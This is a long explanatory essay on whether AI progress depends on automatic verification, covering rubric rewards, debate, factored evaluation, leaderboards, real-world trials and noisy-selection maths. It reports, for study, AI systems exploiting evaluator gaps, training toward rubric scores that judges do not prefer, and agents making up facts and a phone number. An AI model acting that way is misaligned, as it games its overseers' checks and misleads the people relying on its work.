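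Wei uses "low noise" to mean that the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible. A check can fail at this because its results vary randomly or because it consistently measures the wrong thing, and repeating the check helps only with randomness. Georgiev and colleagues encountered the second kind of failure with AlphaEvolve. Some problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but the evaluator could test it only at selected points, and AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the gaps between those points.

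A graded reward shows which of two imperfect solutions is better. One of the 67 problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of the touching pairs, which doesn't change as two cylinders move closer together until they meet. Most benchmarks mark each answer only right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many questions still produces a graded score.

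### Four tasks compared

The table applies the five properties to four tasks. Wei gives the packing problem full marks, and the other ratings are rough judgments.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast | At scale | Low noise | Graded | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 11 hexagons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rapid progress |
| Fixing software that has tests | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Rapid progress, with some fixes that merely pass the tests |
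| Choosing a healthy diet | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Slow progress |
| Choosing a research strategy | No | No | No | No | No | Slowest progress |

Software results can't always be checked reliably, because tests can be wrong. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that writes verifiers, compared the system's tests with the official ones on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. The official tests more often accepted wrong solutions, while the system's tests erred mainly by rejecting correct ones.

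To test the diet, doctors could agree to count heart attacks, but they would have to wait years for enough of them, and many participants wouldn't stick to the diet. Researchers could instead measure cholesterol after a few weeks, which is much faster, but cholesterol is only a proxy for health. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists clinical medicine among the fields that often lack cheap, clear, low-noise evaluators.

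*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts frontier research and product strategy in the hardest of its four categories, because the work is new and nobody can check it automatically. Better checking would solve only part of the problem, since people would still have to decide what they want. In the paper's model, if 30% of a 100-hour project is new, people have to spend 30 hours specifying the new part, even when checking is perfect and takes no effort.

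### Karpathy's conditions and Scale AI's talk

Andrej Karpathy gave a similar account in November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes. Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. The environment has to be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each attempt.

Karpathy's efficiency condition roughly corresponds to Wei's fast checking and checking at scale. Wei's list has no equivalent of resetting, which matters a good deal for strategy because a company that botches a product launch can't go back and try again in the same market. Karpathy's conditions require less agreement among people. A reward only has to be automatic, so an AI model that graded essays would make essay writing rewardable even if readers disputed the grades.

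In his review of 2025, Karpathy wrote that reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked automatically had become the major new stage in training language models. Models that practised on mathematics and code puzzles learned on their own to break problems into intermediate calculations.

Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. The talk also promotes the company's own training environments as a remedy, so Scale AI has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. Its claim that AI agents could automate only about 2.5% of the work in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, is badly out of date. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported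 a score of 41.3%. Many of those projects have no automatic test, so the contrast with mathematics and code is probably less sharp than the talk suggests.

### How well the evidence supports the law

Nobody has measured whether the ease of training is proportional to verifiability. To measure this, researchers would need one number for how verifiable each task is and another for how much a given amount of training improves a model at that task. Wei does not explain how to combine the five properties into one number. A simple average would be misleading, because a test that takes ten years is useless for training no matter how well it scores on the other four.

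The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* They had a language model rate 17,951 tasks from a database of US occupations by how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning. Tasks that require a body, 43.9% of the total, scored zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, one of which was verification. If the average rating is $\bar{S}$, the task's score is

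$$\frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, and construction averaged 7.6. Writers, editors and physicists scored low compared with how much language models can already speed up their work.

Because this index is an average, a task can score high even if its results are hard to verify. A task with a 9 on seven dimensions and a 1 on verification would score 78, which is higher than the top occupation, data entry keyers, at 76. Two other language models produced very similar rankings, but all three could be wrong about training in the same way. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared the scores with what AI has automated, so for now the index assumes something like the verifier's law and can't confirm it.

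Wei's evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. If researchers adopt only benchmarks that are easy to check, every solved benchmark will be easy to check, whether or not AI also improves at tasks that are hard to check. An older essay by Wei, published alongside *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, gives a counterexample. Language models became good at summarisation and translation faster than researchers could develop good tests, so researchers stopped measuring those tasks.

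Checkability is also only one of several reasons why AI might do well at some tasks and badly at others. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, discusses more of them in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. One is how easily a model can be given the information it needs. Programmers can paste their code into a model, but a colleague who manages the finances of Toner's research centre has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. AI also struggles with physical work and in settings where an opponent is trying to make it fail. Karpathy has since added that companies choose what to train on partly by how much revenue it could bring. Code is easy to check, easy to give to a model and very profitable, so rapid progress in coding is weak evidence about which of these reasons matters most.

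Even when results are easy to check, AI may not keep improving. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026), the model Claude Fable 5.1 improved a program that packs circles of different sizes into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The project broke ten records for $27.72, but the simple starting program had already beaten all ten before the model changed anything. Some of the records were weak. The record total was 5.164 for 101 circles but only 5.055 for 102, so adding a tiny circle to the 101-circle packing would have beaten the 102-circle record. The model's changes raised the combined score by about another 1%, and nearly all of that gain came from the first $4.96, perhaps because little room for improvement remained.

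### Making tasks easier to check

People can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Wei mentions answer keys for mathematics problems and test cases for code. Writing a proof in a form that a proof checker accepts is another example. Wei also expects the law to cover physical problems, such as finding a better catalyst, provided someone builds a system to measure the results quickly and at scale.

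Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without an answer key, checking the answer to a contest problem is almost as hard as solving the problem. A company can write thousands of problems with keys and train a model on them, but it wants the model to solve problems for which nobody has a key, so it is relying on the skill to carry over. AlphaEvolve doesn't rely on skill carrying over, because it can check its solutions to the problem it is working on.

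Sometimes mathematicians find a faster way to check an answer. Since the 1970s they have had a quick random test for the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), although *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) cites matrix multiplication as a task where, unlike in Sudoku, checking has no great advantage over solving. The test is to multiply a random column of zeros and ones by the two original matrices in turn, separately multiply the same column by the proposed answer, and compare the results. A wrong answer fails each test at least half the time, so it will pass 20 tests less than once in a million.

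AI can now do some of the work of making results checkable. On four benchmarks, the verifiers that *Veritas* generated matched the official verdicts more closely than those from seven other set-ups using the same model.

All this could help extend rapid progress to new tasks, but it makes the law harder to test. Suppose AI becomes good at planning research after someone writes a detailed marking scheme for research plans. A supporter of the law could say that the scheme made planning verifiable and count the result as evidence for the law. For a fair test, researchers would have to rate how verifiable each task is before training starts.

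### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, disagree about whether evaluating work is easier than producing it. The answer partly determines how many tasks can be checked. Jan Leike says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is generally easier. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

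John Wentworth takes the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a post about his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth believes that most goods in an ordinary house are bad in ways their owner would notice only on close study. Since buyers don't notice, manufacturers have little reason to fix the faults. The discussion below the post adds the example of a project that needs 100 workers to all do their part correctly. If the project fails, each worker may never learn whether their own part was right. Someone who pays for software will similarly find it hard to confirm that it has no security holes.

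One commenter replied that studying popular products more often reveals clever design, and that a purchase only has to improve the buyer's life, not be the best possible. Another argued that a good reviewer can send back anything too hard to follow, which leaves only the mistakes that a reviewer confidently overlooks.

Both sides have a point, because they have different checks in mind. It is often easy to confirm a fault that someone has pointed out, but much harder to confirm that there are no faults, since the checker has to consider every way the thing could fail. In an extreme example from computer science, anyone can write a one-line program that stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. A cautious customer can still accept only programs that obviously stop, though this means rejecting some good ones.

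The verifier's law can hold even if Wentworth's objection is right, since it doesn't require checking a task to always be easier than doing it. But it does depend on people recognising which tasks they can really check. If they often mistake work that looks good for work that is good, rapid progress is limited to fewer tasks than it seems, and training on the others will mostly make the work look better.

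### What this means for the stall argument

On Wei's view, progress does depend on feedback that is fast, cheap and agreed on, and research judgment and strategy mostly lack it. But AI research also includes many tasks with excellent feedback, such as making code run faster, and progress on those could speed up progress overall. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind also reports that a scheduling method the system found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google can use these savings to train better models, which may then find further savings.

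Each such gain is small. A 23% speedup shortens a calculation by about 19%, so a 1% saving in training time implies that the calculation took up only about 5% of that time. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the calculation's running time to zero, Google would have saved only about 5%. A large overall effect would have to come from many such improvements.

Research judgment also limits the overall gain, just as testing does in a laboratory. If AI cannot help with a fifth of the work, research can become at most five times faster, though that would still be a large gain. Researchers need less judgment when experiments need few resources, because a team that can try 100 ideas doesn't have to know in advance which is best. This works less well for ideas that researchers can test only at full scale.

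Some people expect AI's unevenness to disappear once AI can automate AI research, because it could then do the research needed to fix its own weaknesses. Toner thinks they might be right but doubts that we should assume so. To make a model better at business strategy, an automated researcher would still have to find out whether the new model's strategies were better than the old one's. It would need a way to evaluate strategies without an objective test, unless skills the model learned on objectively testable tasks carried over to strategy.

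## The case that other kinds of evaluation can take over

Editors choose between manuscripts, and company boards choose between strategies, without an objective test. They make mistakes, but few people think their choices are no better than chance. AI developers may be able to rely on judgment in the same way. On this view, objective scoring is one source of feedback among several, and the stall argument's fourth premise (that the substitutes are too noisy, too expensive or too easy to game) is wrong or at least exaggerated.

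*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys other kinds of evaluation. People can judge each answer. Rubrics and model judges can apply people's standards to far more answers than anyone could read. A model can also compare its own attempts, or act in an environment and observe the result. Feedback gets cheaper as people do less of the judging, but Yang and colleagues warn that it is easier to exploit when it rests on less independent evidence.

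Developers can combine different kinds of evaluation. They can train a model with a cheap, rough grader, then pay experts to check whether it has really improved. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) took this approach to research planning in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, where they write that a grader's scores "can be imperfect, so long as they are directionally correct".

### Proofs that a computer can check

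One option is to turn an open-ended task into a checkable one, and mathematics has gone furthest in doing this. Mathematicians rely on far more results than they can check themselves, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck. The remedy is to rewrite proofs as code that the proof assistant Lean can check. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says this lets people who have never met work together. One mathematician lays out the structure of a proof and others fill in the gaps.

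AI systems now write such code too. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions, each with a Lean proof, to ten problems on which it said the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) puts the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts it at roughly $2,000 for all ten. Either sum is small, but Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

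The company's October 6 release gave more information about failures. It contained 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, puts the computing for each result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

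Some results came without proof code that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. Within a day, it had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). That low rate includes only the errors people found in one day. An expert checking one manuscript per working day would need almost three years to check them all.

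A checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the code, so somebody still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians had in mind. It can't tell whether a result matters, and a program could produce endless correct theorems that nobody wants. A valid Lean proof also doesn't settle questions of credit or academic standards. The August results set off a dispute over those standards, covered in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for correctness and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians.

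Supporters of the verifier's law can fairly claim all of this as evidence for their view, since the rapid progress came where a computer could check the result. Mathematics shows that a field can make much of its work checkable by computer, but few other fields have anything like a formal language in which to do it.

### Unsolved problems as tests

Unsolved problems can also replace saturated benchmarks. Epoch AI has collected some in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve each one, but a program can check any proposed solution. No answer key exists that could leak into the training data, and a model can't reach the top score by matching human experts. Epoch AI says such problems are hard to devise, but testing models on them is cheap.

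An unsolved problem works best as a test before anyone publishes a solution, because later models may have trained on that solution. A model's failure is also hard to interpret, because the problem may be far beyond anyone's reach or may have no solution of the required kind.

Successes can mislead too if people help to select them. First Proof was a challenge of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. OpenAI described the work as a fast sprint that fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. If a person picks the most promising of several proofs, the result partly measures that person's ability to recognise a good proof. A fairer test would fix the list of problems and the number of attempts beforehand, and report every failure.

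### Ought's eye-surgery example

Most questions about strategy or research have no formal version to give to a program. Ought proposed breaking the evaluation of a hard answer into questions that a non-expert can judge. Its example is a patient who is deciding between glasses and laser eye surgery and cannot tell which of two disagreeing experts is right.

The patient first asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, because the answer is easy to check. One expert answers "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and another answers "fraud, cancer risk". The patient reads the posts and rewards the expert whose list matches them better. The patient can ask about the most recent clinical trial in the same way.

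The patient then asks the harder question of which factors to consider in the decision. The patient could not have chosen between two rival lists unaided, but can now compare both with the answers about the posts and the trial. The patient then asks how surgery and glasses compare on each factor, and splits up any comparison that is still too hard. Finally, the patient asks what decision follows from these comparisons, and so has grounds for rewarding either the expert who said yes or the one who said no. Ought calls this method factored evaluation. It assumes only that the experts want the reward, not that they care about the patient.

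The number of questions can grow quickly. If every question needs three simpler ones and this happens five times over, there are $3^5 = 243$ questions at the lowest level. Omissions are another danger. If ten Reddit posts and one trial all leave out a rare complication, the patient could judge every small question correctly and still make the wrong decision.

Ought tested the idea with people. In one experiment, the judge had to decide whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice, could have worked. Only the experts had read a Wikipedia article about it. Ought started with questions that have right answers and planned to move on to questions about what people should do. The talk gives no success rates.

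### Judging the process instead of the outcome

In 2022 Ought made a broader argument for judging how a system reaches an answer. Machine learning usually supervises outcomes, with an algorithm adjusting the system toward whatever gave good results. Supervising the process means checking that each step is sensible. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one like it before, because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it.

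Ought's main example is a review of the evidence on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer defines the question precisely, searches for studies, and checks whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people without glaring flaws. The reviewer discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none pass, the reviewer broadens the question and searches again. An AI system could learn each step from human examples and feedback, without anyone having to wait years to see whether the supplements worked.

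Rewarding a system for its steps instead of its outcomes would help most with long-term forecasts, policy and research planning, where data on outcomes are expensive or impossible to get. A system trained this way has no outcome measure to game, but it could still learn to produce steps that merely look sensible to its supervisor.

Ought explains why training on outcomes might still prevail over process supervision. Training a whole system at once to raise a given metric almost always produces a better score on that metric, though the system's parts then lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both moved from carefully structured systems to networks trained end to end, but both fields had good metrics. Training on outcomes has no such advantage where there is no metric, so process supervision has its best chance on the tasks that worry proponents of the stall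 argument. Process supervision does require people to know what a good process looks like. Methodologists have written instructions for reviewing medical evidence, but nobody has written comparable instructions for choosing a research direction.

### Experiments on debate

Debate is a way to break up an evaluation with less work. Two AI systems defend different answers and a judge picks one. If the systems disagree about the large question, they should also disagree about one of the smaller questions it depends on. In the example with 243 questions, the judge could follow the disagreement down through five levels and settle only one question at the bottom.

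Experimenters often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a lone adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time. The 2025 paper *Confirmation bias* describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more with stronger advisers, so their accuracy fell as the advisers improved. Someone who relies on a single capable AI system could have the same problem.

Debate seems to help people judge more accurately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 participants and more than 40 with language models as judges. The human judges became more accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The improvement only just reached statistical significance, and the fall did not. With more than 40 experiments, one would expect about two to reach significance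 by chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments on code and logic, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings of models that showed no benefit, the judges checked much less after seeing a critique and treated its objections as evidence rather than as claims to verify. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit at lower cost.

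Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the advisers work through their differences step by step until they agreed. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%, apparently because the stronger judges could learn something from the advisers' disagreement.

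The code and logic experiments used tasks with right answers because the researchers needed them to score the judges. The claim that debate would work on open-ended questions is therefore an extrapolation. The most encouraging results also come from human judges, who could help a developer compare finished models but are too slow for training.

### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics are the substitute that developers can most easily use in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) uses a separate checklist of 7–20 items for each question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Two "essential" items require the right formula and the safe dose. Others check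 whether the answer explains the lower dose or uses the patient's data correctly.

A model judge decides whether the answer satisfies each item. If $c_j$ is 1 for a satisfied item and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In one version of the checklist, essential items weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings about typical mistakes 0.9. An answer that applied the formula and used the patient's data correctly, but recommended all 780 units without a warning, might earn 1.7 of the 5.3 points available for this question, a score of 0.32. The model can learn from partial credit, but in this case the credit goes to an answer that gives dangerous advice.

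Gunjal and colleagues got the best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher (relative) than one trained with marks from a judge that had no rubric. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the marks in both training and testing, so part of the gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to mark highly. The 7% gain on GPQA is a better sign that the rubrics taught the model something, because GPQA's science questions have fixed answers and can be marked objectively.

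Expert labour is the main cost of rubrics. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost of producing such rubrics by hand prohibitive. Gunjal and colleagues found a way to avoid much of that cost. On part of HealthBench, a model trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, while one trained with rubrics that an AI model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. Without the reference answers, the score was 32.0%. The experts' knowledge still mattered, but they didn't have to write the rubrics themselves.

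Bansal, Amer and colleagues at Vanguard, an investment company, used even less expert time in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). They wanted a model that rewrites questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, checked the resulting scores against expert grades they had set aside, and combined the scores with an automatic measure of search quality.

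The benefit came mainly from distinguishing more finely between attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 43% of cases ($0.9^8$), and the model then learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score. In practice, a pass-or-fail reward distinguished between attempts in only 6.5% of groups, while the combined reward did so in 44%. Search results improved by up to 6–7%. The experiment used a public set of general questions with known answers, so it remains unclear how well the method works on the financial questions the company cares about.

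#### Research plans and short stories

People who expect a stall count research judgment among the abilities that nobody can score. Goel and colleagues had a language model read published papers and extract a research goal from each, along with ten features that a good plan for it should have. This gave them 6,872 training goals in machine learning alone. The model being trained wrote a plan from the goal alone, and a copy of it from before training graded the plan. The grader was also given the list of features, which made judging a plan much easier than writing one.

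Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of goals, and approved 84% of the rubric items. This is strong evidence that training doesn't need an objective score, since experts who had no part in the training saw the improvement. The trained model was fairly small, though, and still did worse than GPT-5-Thinking, the best model in the comparison. Nobody carried out the plans to see which led to better research. Goel and colleagues also left human researchers to decide which goals are new or valuable, which may be the harder part of research judgment. A rubric taken from a published paper might even penalise a plan that is better than the paper's own.

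In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that training against a fixed rubric tends to stop helping after a while, and that a model can raise its rubric score while judges without the rubric come to prefer the untrained version. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by changing the rubric during training on short stories and health questions.

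The model writes several stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The researchers add a criterion after every 100 training steps, giving it half the total weight and splitting the other half equally among the older ones. This changes the reward by the time the model has learned to exploit one criterion.

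Improvement levelled off within a few hundred steps with a fixed rubric but continued beyond 1,000 with the changing one, and human readers preferred the resulting model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The researchers used no human labels or stronger model as a teacher. But they started from a small model with a lot to learn about writing, so the result doesn't show that the best models could teach themselves in the same way. Someone also has to think of the next criterion, which gets harder as the obvious ones run out.

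### Votes by users

Pairwise comparisons are also used in public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, a visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site needs no answer key or definition of quality. Visitors supply the questions and the judgments in return for free use of the models, so votes cost very little.

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark out of ten. A statistical model turns many such choices into ratings. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A wins is

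$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Motwani and colleagues also used this kind of rating, but with GPT-5.2 as the judge instead of users. On one fiction benchmark, their trained model was rated 1181 and the original 1000, which corresponds to the trained model winning 73.9% of comparisons between the two. The scale has no top score, so it can't saturate as an exam does.

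Developers have found ways to game Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model there privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, which makes an even match look like a 53% win rate. If the versions differ in quality, some of the apparent gain is real, but outsiders can't tell how much. The site could fix this by publishing every result or by collecting new votes for the version a company chooses.

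The other weakness is that users reward what they can see, and more votes would not fix it. They can tell whether a joke is funny, but a patient who can't judge between two eye surgeons won't be any better at judging between two chatbots.

### Long trials in the real world

Some researchers have largely stopped relying on a single score and instead watch AI systems do substantial jobs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) identifies five features of these trials, though a trial needn't have all of them. The AI usually works in a real setting, on a job that would take a person days or weeks. Evaluators run one job or a handful, may step in when the AI gets stuck on something irrelevant, and read the record of what it did instead of averaging scores.

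For example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. It took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of standard tests and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from a standard compiler with its optimisations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. Enthusiasts were impressed that months of expert work had been done in days, but critics objected that no good engineer would release such a compiler. The 99% pass rate could not settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagreed about which standard to apply.

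Anthropic and the company Andon Labs also had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it set prices, managed stock and dealt with customers. In the first phase it lost money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. With newer models it made a weekly profit, though Wall Street Journal journalists still talked it into giving stock away. Profit is an objective measure, but it would not have shown how easily customers could manipulate Claude.

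Kapoor and colleagues ran their own trial, in which an AI agent had to write a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent finished and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. It needed one piece of avoidable help, after it lost track of its login details. The record also showed that it had made up a phone number for Apple's form. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, which Apple's reviewers either missed or didn't mind. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

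The obvious objection is that a single run doesn't support firm conclusions. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that chance differences between runs may be larger than the differences between models, so such trials can't rank models. The trials are also difficult to repeat, because websites, prices and customers change, and a later agent may find an account of the earlier trial online. Judging the results takes expertise and a lot of time. Kapoor and colleagues defend the trials as a way to learn what AI can do at its best, since one success is enough to show that something is possible.

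Developers may have little choice but to use other kinds of evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model. According to the card, the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", so the company relies more on noisier evidence.

Such trials are too slow and expensive to train on directly. A thousand training steps with eight attempts each would cost $8 million at the app trial's price. If each step had to wait ten days for Apple, the training would take 27 years. But evaluators can still use what they learn from a trial to improve cheaper methods. After reading about the invented phone number, for instance, a developer could add "does not make up personal details" to a rubric and have a model check it in every training run.

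## How much progress survives noisy or biased evaluation

Every substitute for objective evaluation is sometimes wrong. According to the stall argument's fourth premise, these errors help keep developers from learning which changes improve a system. How much progress is lost depends on how closely the scores track true quality. For a simple kind of search, one can calculate the loss exactly.

### Keeping the best of ten variants

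Suppose researchers make $n$ variants of a system, score each one and keep the highest scorer. In *Sampling with Costs*, Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015) calculated how good the winner will be on average. They had job interviews in mind, where a committee may misjudge any of the candidates, but the same calculation applies to machine-learning experiments.

Let $X$ be the amount by which a variant's true quality differs from the average, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, or typical size, of these differences. The score is $W = X + Y$, where $Y$ is an error with standard deviation $b$. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent and both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a variant that scores $w$ has an expected true quality of

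$$E[X \mid W = w] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + b^2}\, w$$

The fraction is less than 1 because part of any high score is probably luck. The highest of $n$ scores is on average $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + b^2}\,\kappa_n$, where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal numbers. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected advantage over an average variant:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + b^2}}\,\kappa_n = \rho\,\sigma\,\kappa_n$$

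Here $\rho = \sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + b^2}$ is the correlation between the score and true quality.

For ten variants, $\kappa_n$ is about 1.54. With $\sigma = 1$, researchers gain 1.54 per round if the score is perfect, 0.77 if the correlation is 0.5, and nothing if it is zero. So a mediocre score slows this kind of search in proportion to the lost correlation, and the search stops only when the score carries no information.

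Testing more variants at once is a poor way to make up the loss, because $\kappa_n$ grows very slowly. With a correlation of 0.5, researchers would need nearly 600 variants to match the gain from ten variants with a perfect score. Running a second round works much better. If they make ten new variants of the first winner, and these differ from each other as much as the first ten did, the two rounds together gain 1.54 from 20 variants. This is one reason small, frequent steps worked so well in speech research.

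Inaccurate scores do more harm when tests are costly because, as Skufca and ben-Avraham point out, they reduce the gain from each test and so make fewer tests worth running. In their example, a tenfold cut in the cost per test raises the number of items worth testing from 10 to 70, and the gain with perfect measurement from 1.54 to 2.38. Their formulas also imply that if testing one variant costs more than about $0.28\,\rho\,\sigma$ (in the same units as quality), researchers do better to pick a variant at random. This is a kind of stall, and it can happen even when the score still carries some information.

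The formula relies on assumptions that real research may not satisfy. If a few variants are enormously better than the rest, which a normal distribution rules out, testing many variants yields a much larger gain than the formula predicts. The errors may also depend on quality. For example, reviewers might find the most original work the hardest to judge, in which case the formula would overstate the gain. Later rounds may also bring smaller gains if the variants become more alike as the easy improvements run out.

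### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Some of a judge's errors change from one judgment to the next, because the judge was tired or happened to see an unusual example. This is noise, and averaging several judgments reduces it. Other errors are common to all the judges. If they all overrate confident prose, a confidently written variant will score too high no matter how many of them read it. This is bias. (A bias that raises every variant's score equally does no harm, since the order stays the same.)

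Suppose true quality has a spread of 1, the bias differs between variants with a spread of 1, and a single judgment has noise of 3, all independent and normal. With $k$ judgments per variant, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1 + 9/k}}$$

Judging each of ten variants once gives a gain of 0.46, and averaging nine judgments of each gives 0.89. More judgments cannot raise the gain above 1.09. Nine judgments therefore achieve most of the gain possible from averaging, and after that a developer would do better to look for judges with different biases.

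A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between judging more variants and judging each one more carefully. In the same example, 90 judgments yield a gain of 0.74 with 90 variants judged once each, 0.91 with 30 variants judged three times each, and 0.89 with ten variants judged nine times each. These figures leave out the cost of making the variants, which would favour having fewer.

Better measurement is valuable even when it produces no new ideas. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) examines what an organisation that chooses several proposals from a list by their estimated value would gain from more accurate estimates of the same proposals. For a laboratory that funds three projects out of ten, with the errors above, increasing the number of judgments per project from one to nine would raise the average true quality of the chosen three from 0.32 to 0.62.

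Benchmarks can still rank models correctly when their answer keys are noisy. Suppose a random fifth of the answers in the key to a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time will appear to score 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time will appear to score 68%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but the better model stays ahead. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that noisy labels need not prevent reliable comparisons. When annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect one label per example and spend the rest of the budget on more examples. But the mistakes have to be random. If the key contained the mistakes that one of the models tends to make, that model would get credit for them.

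### The price of a small improvement

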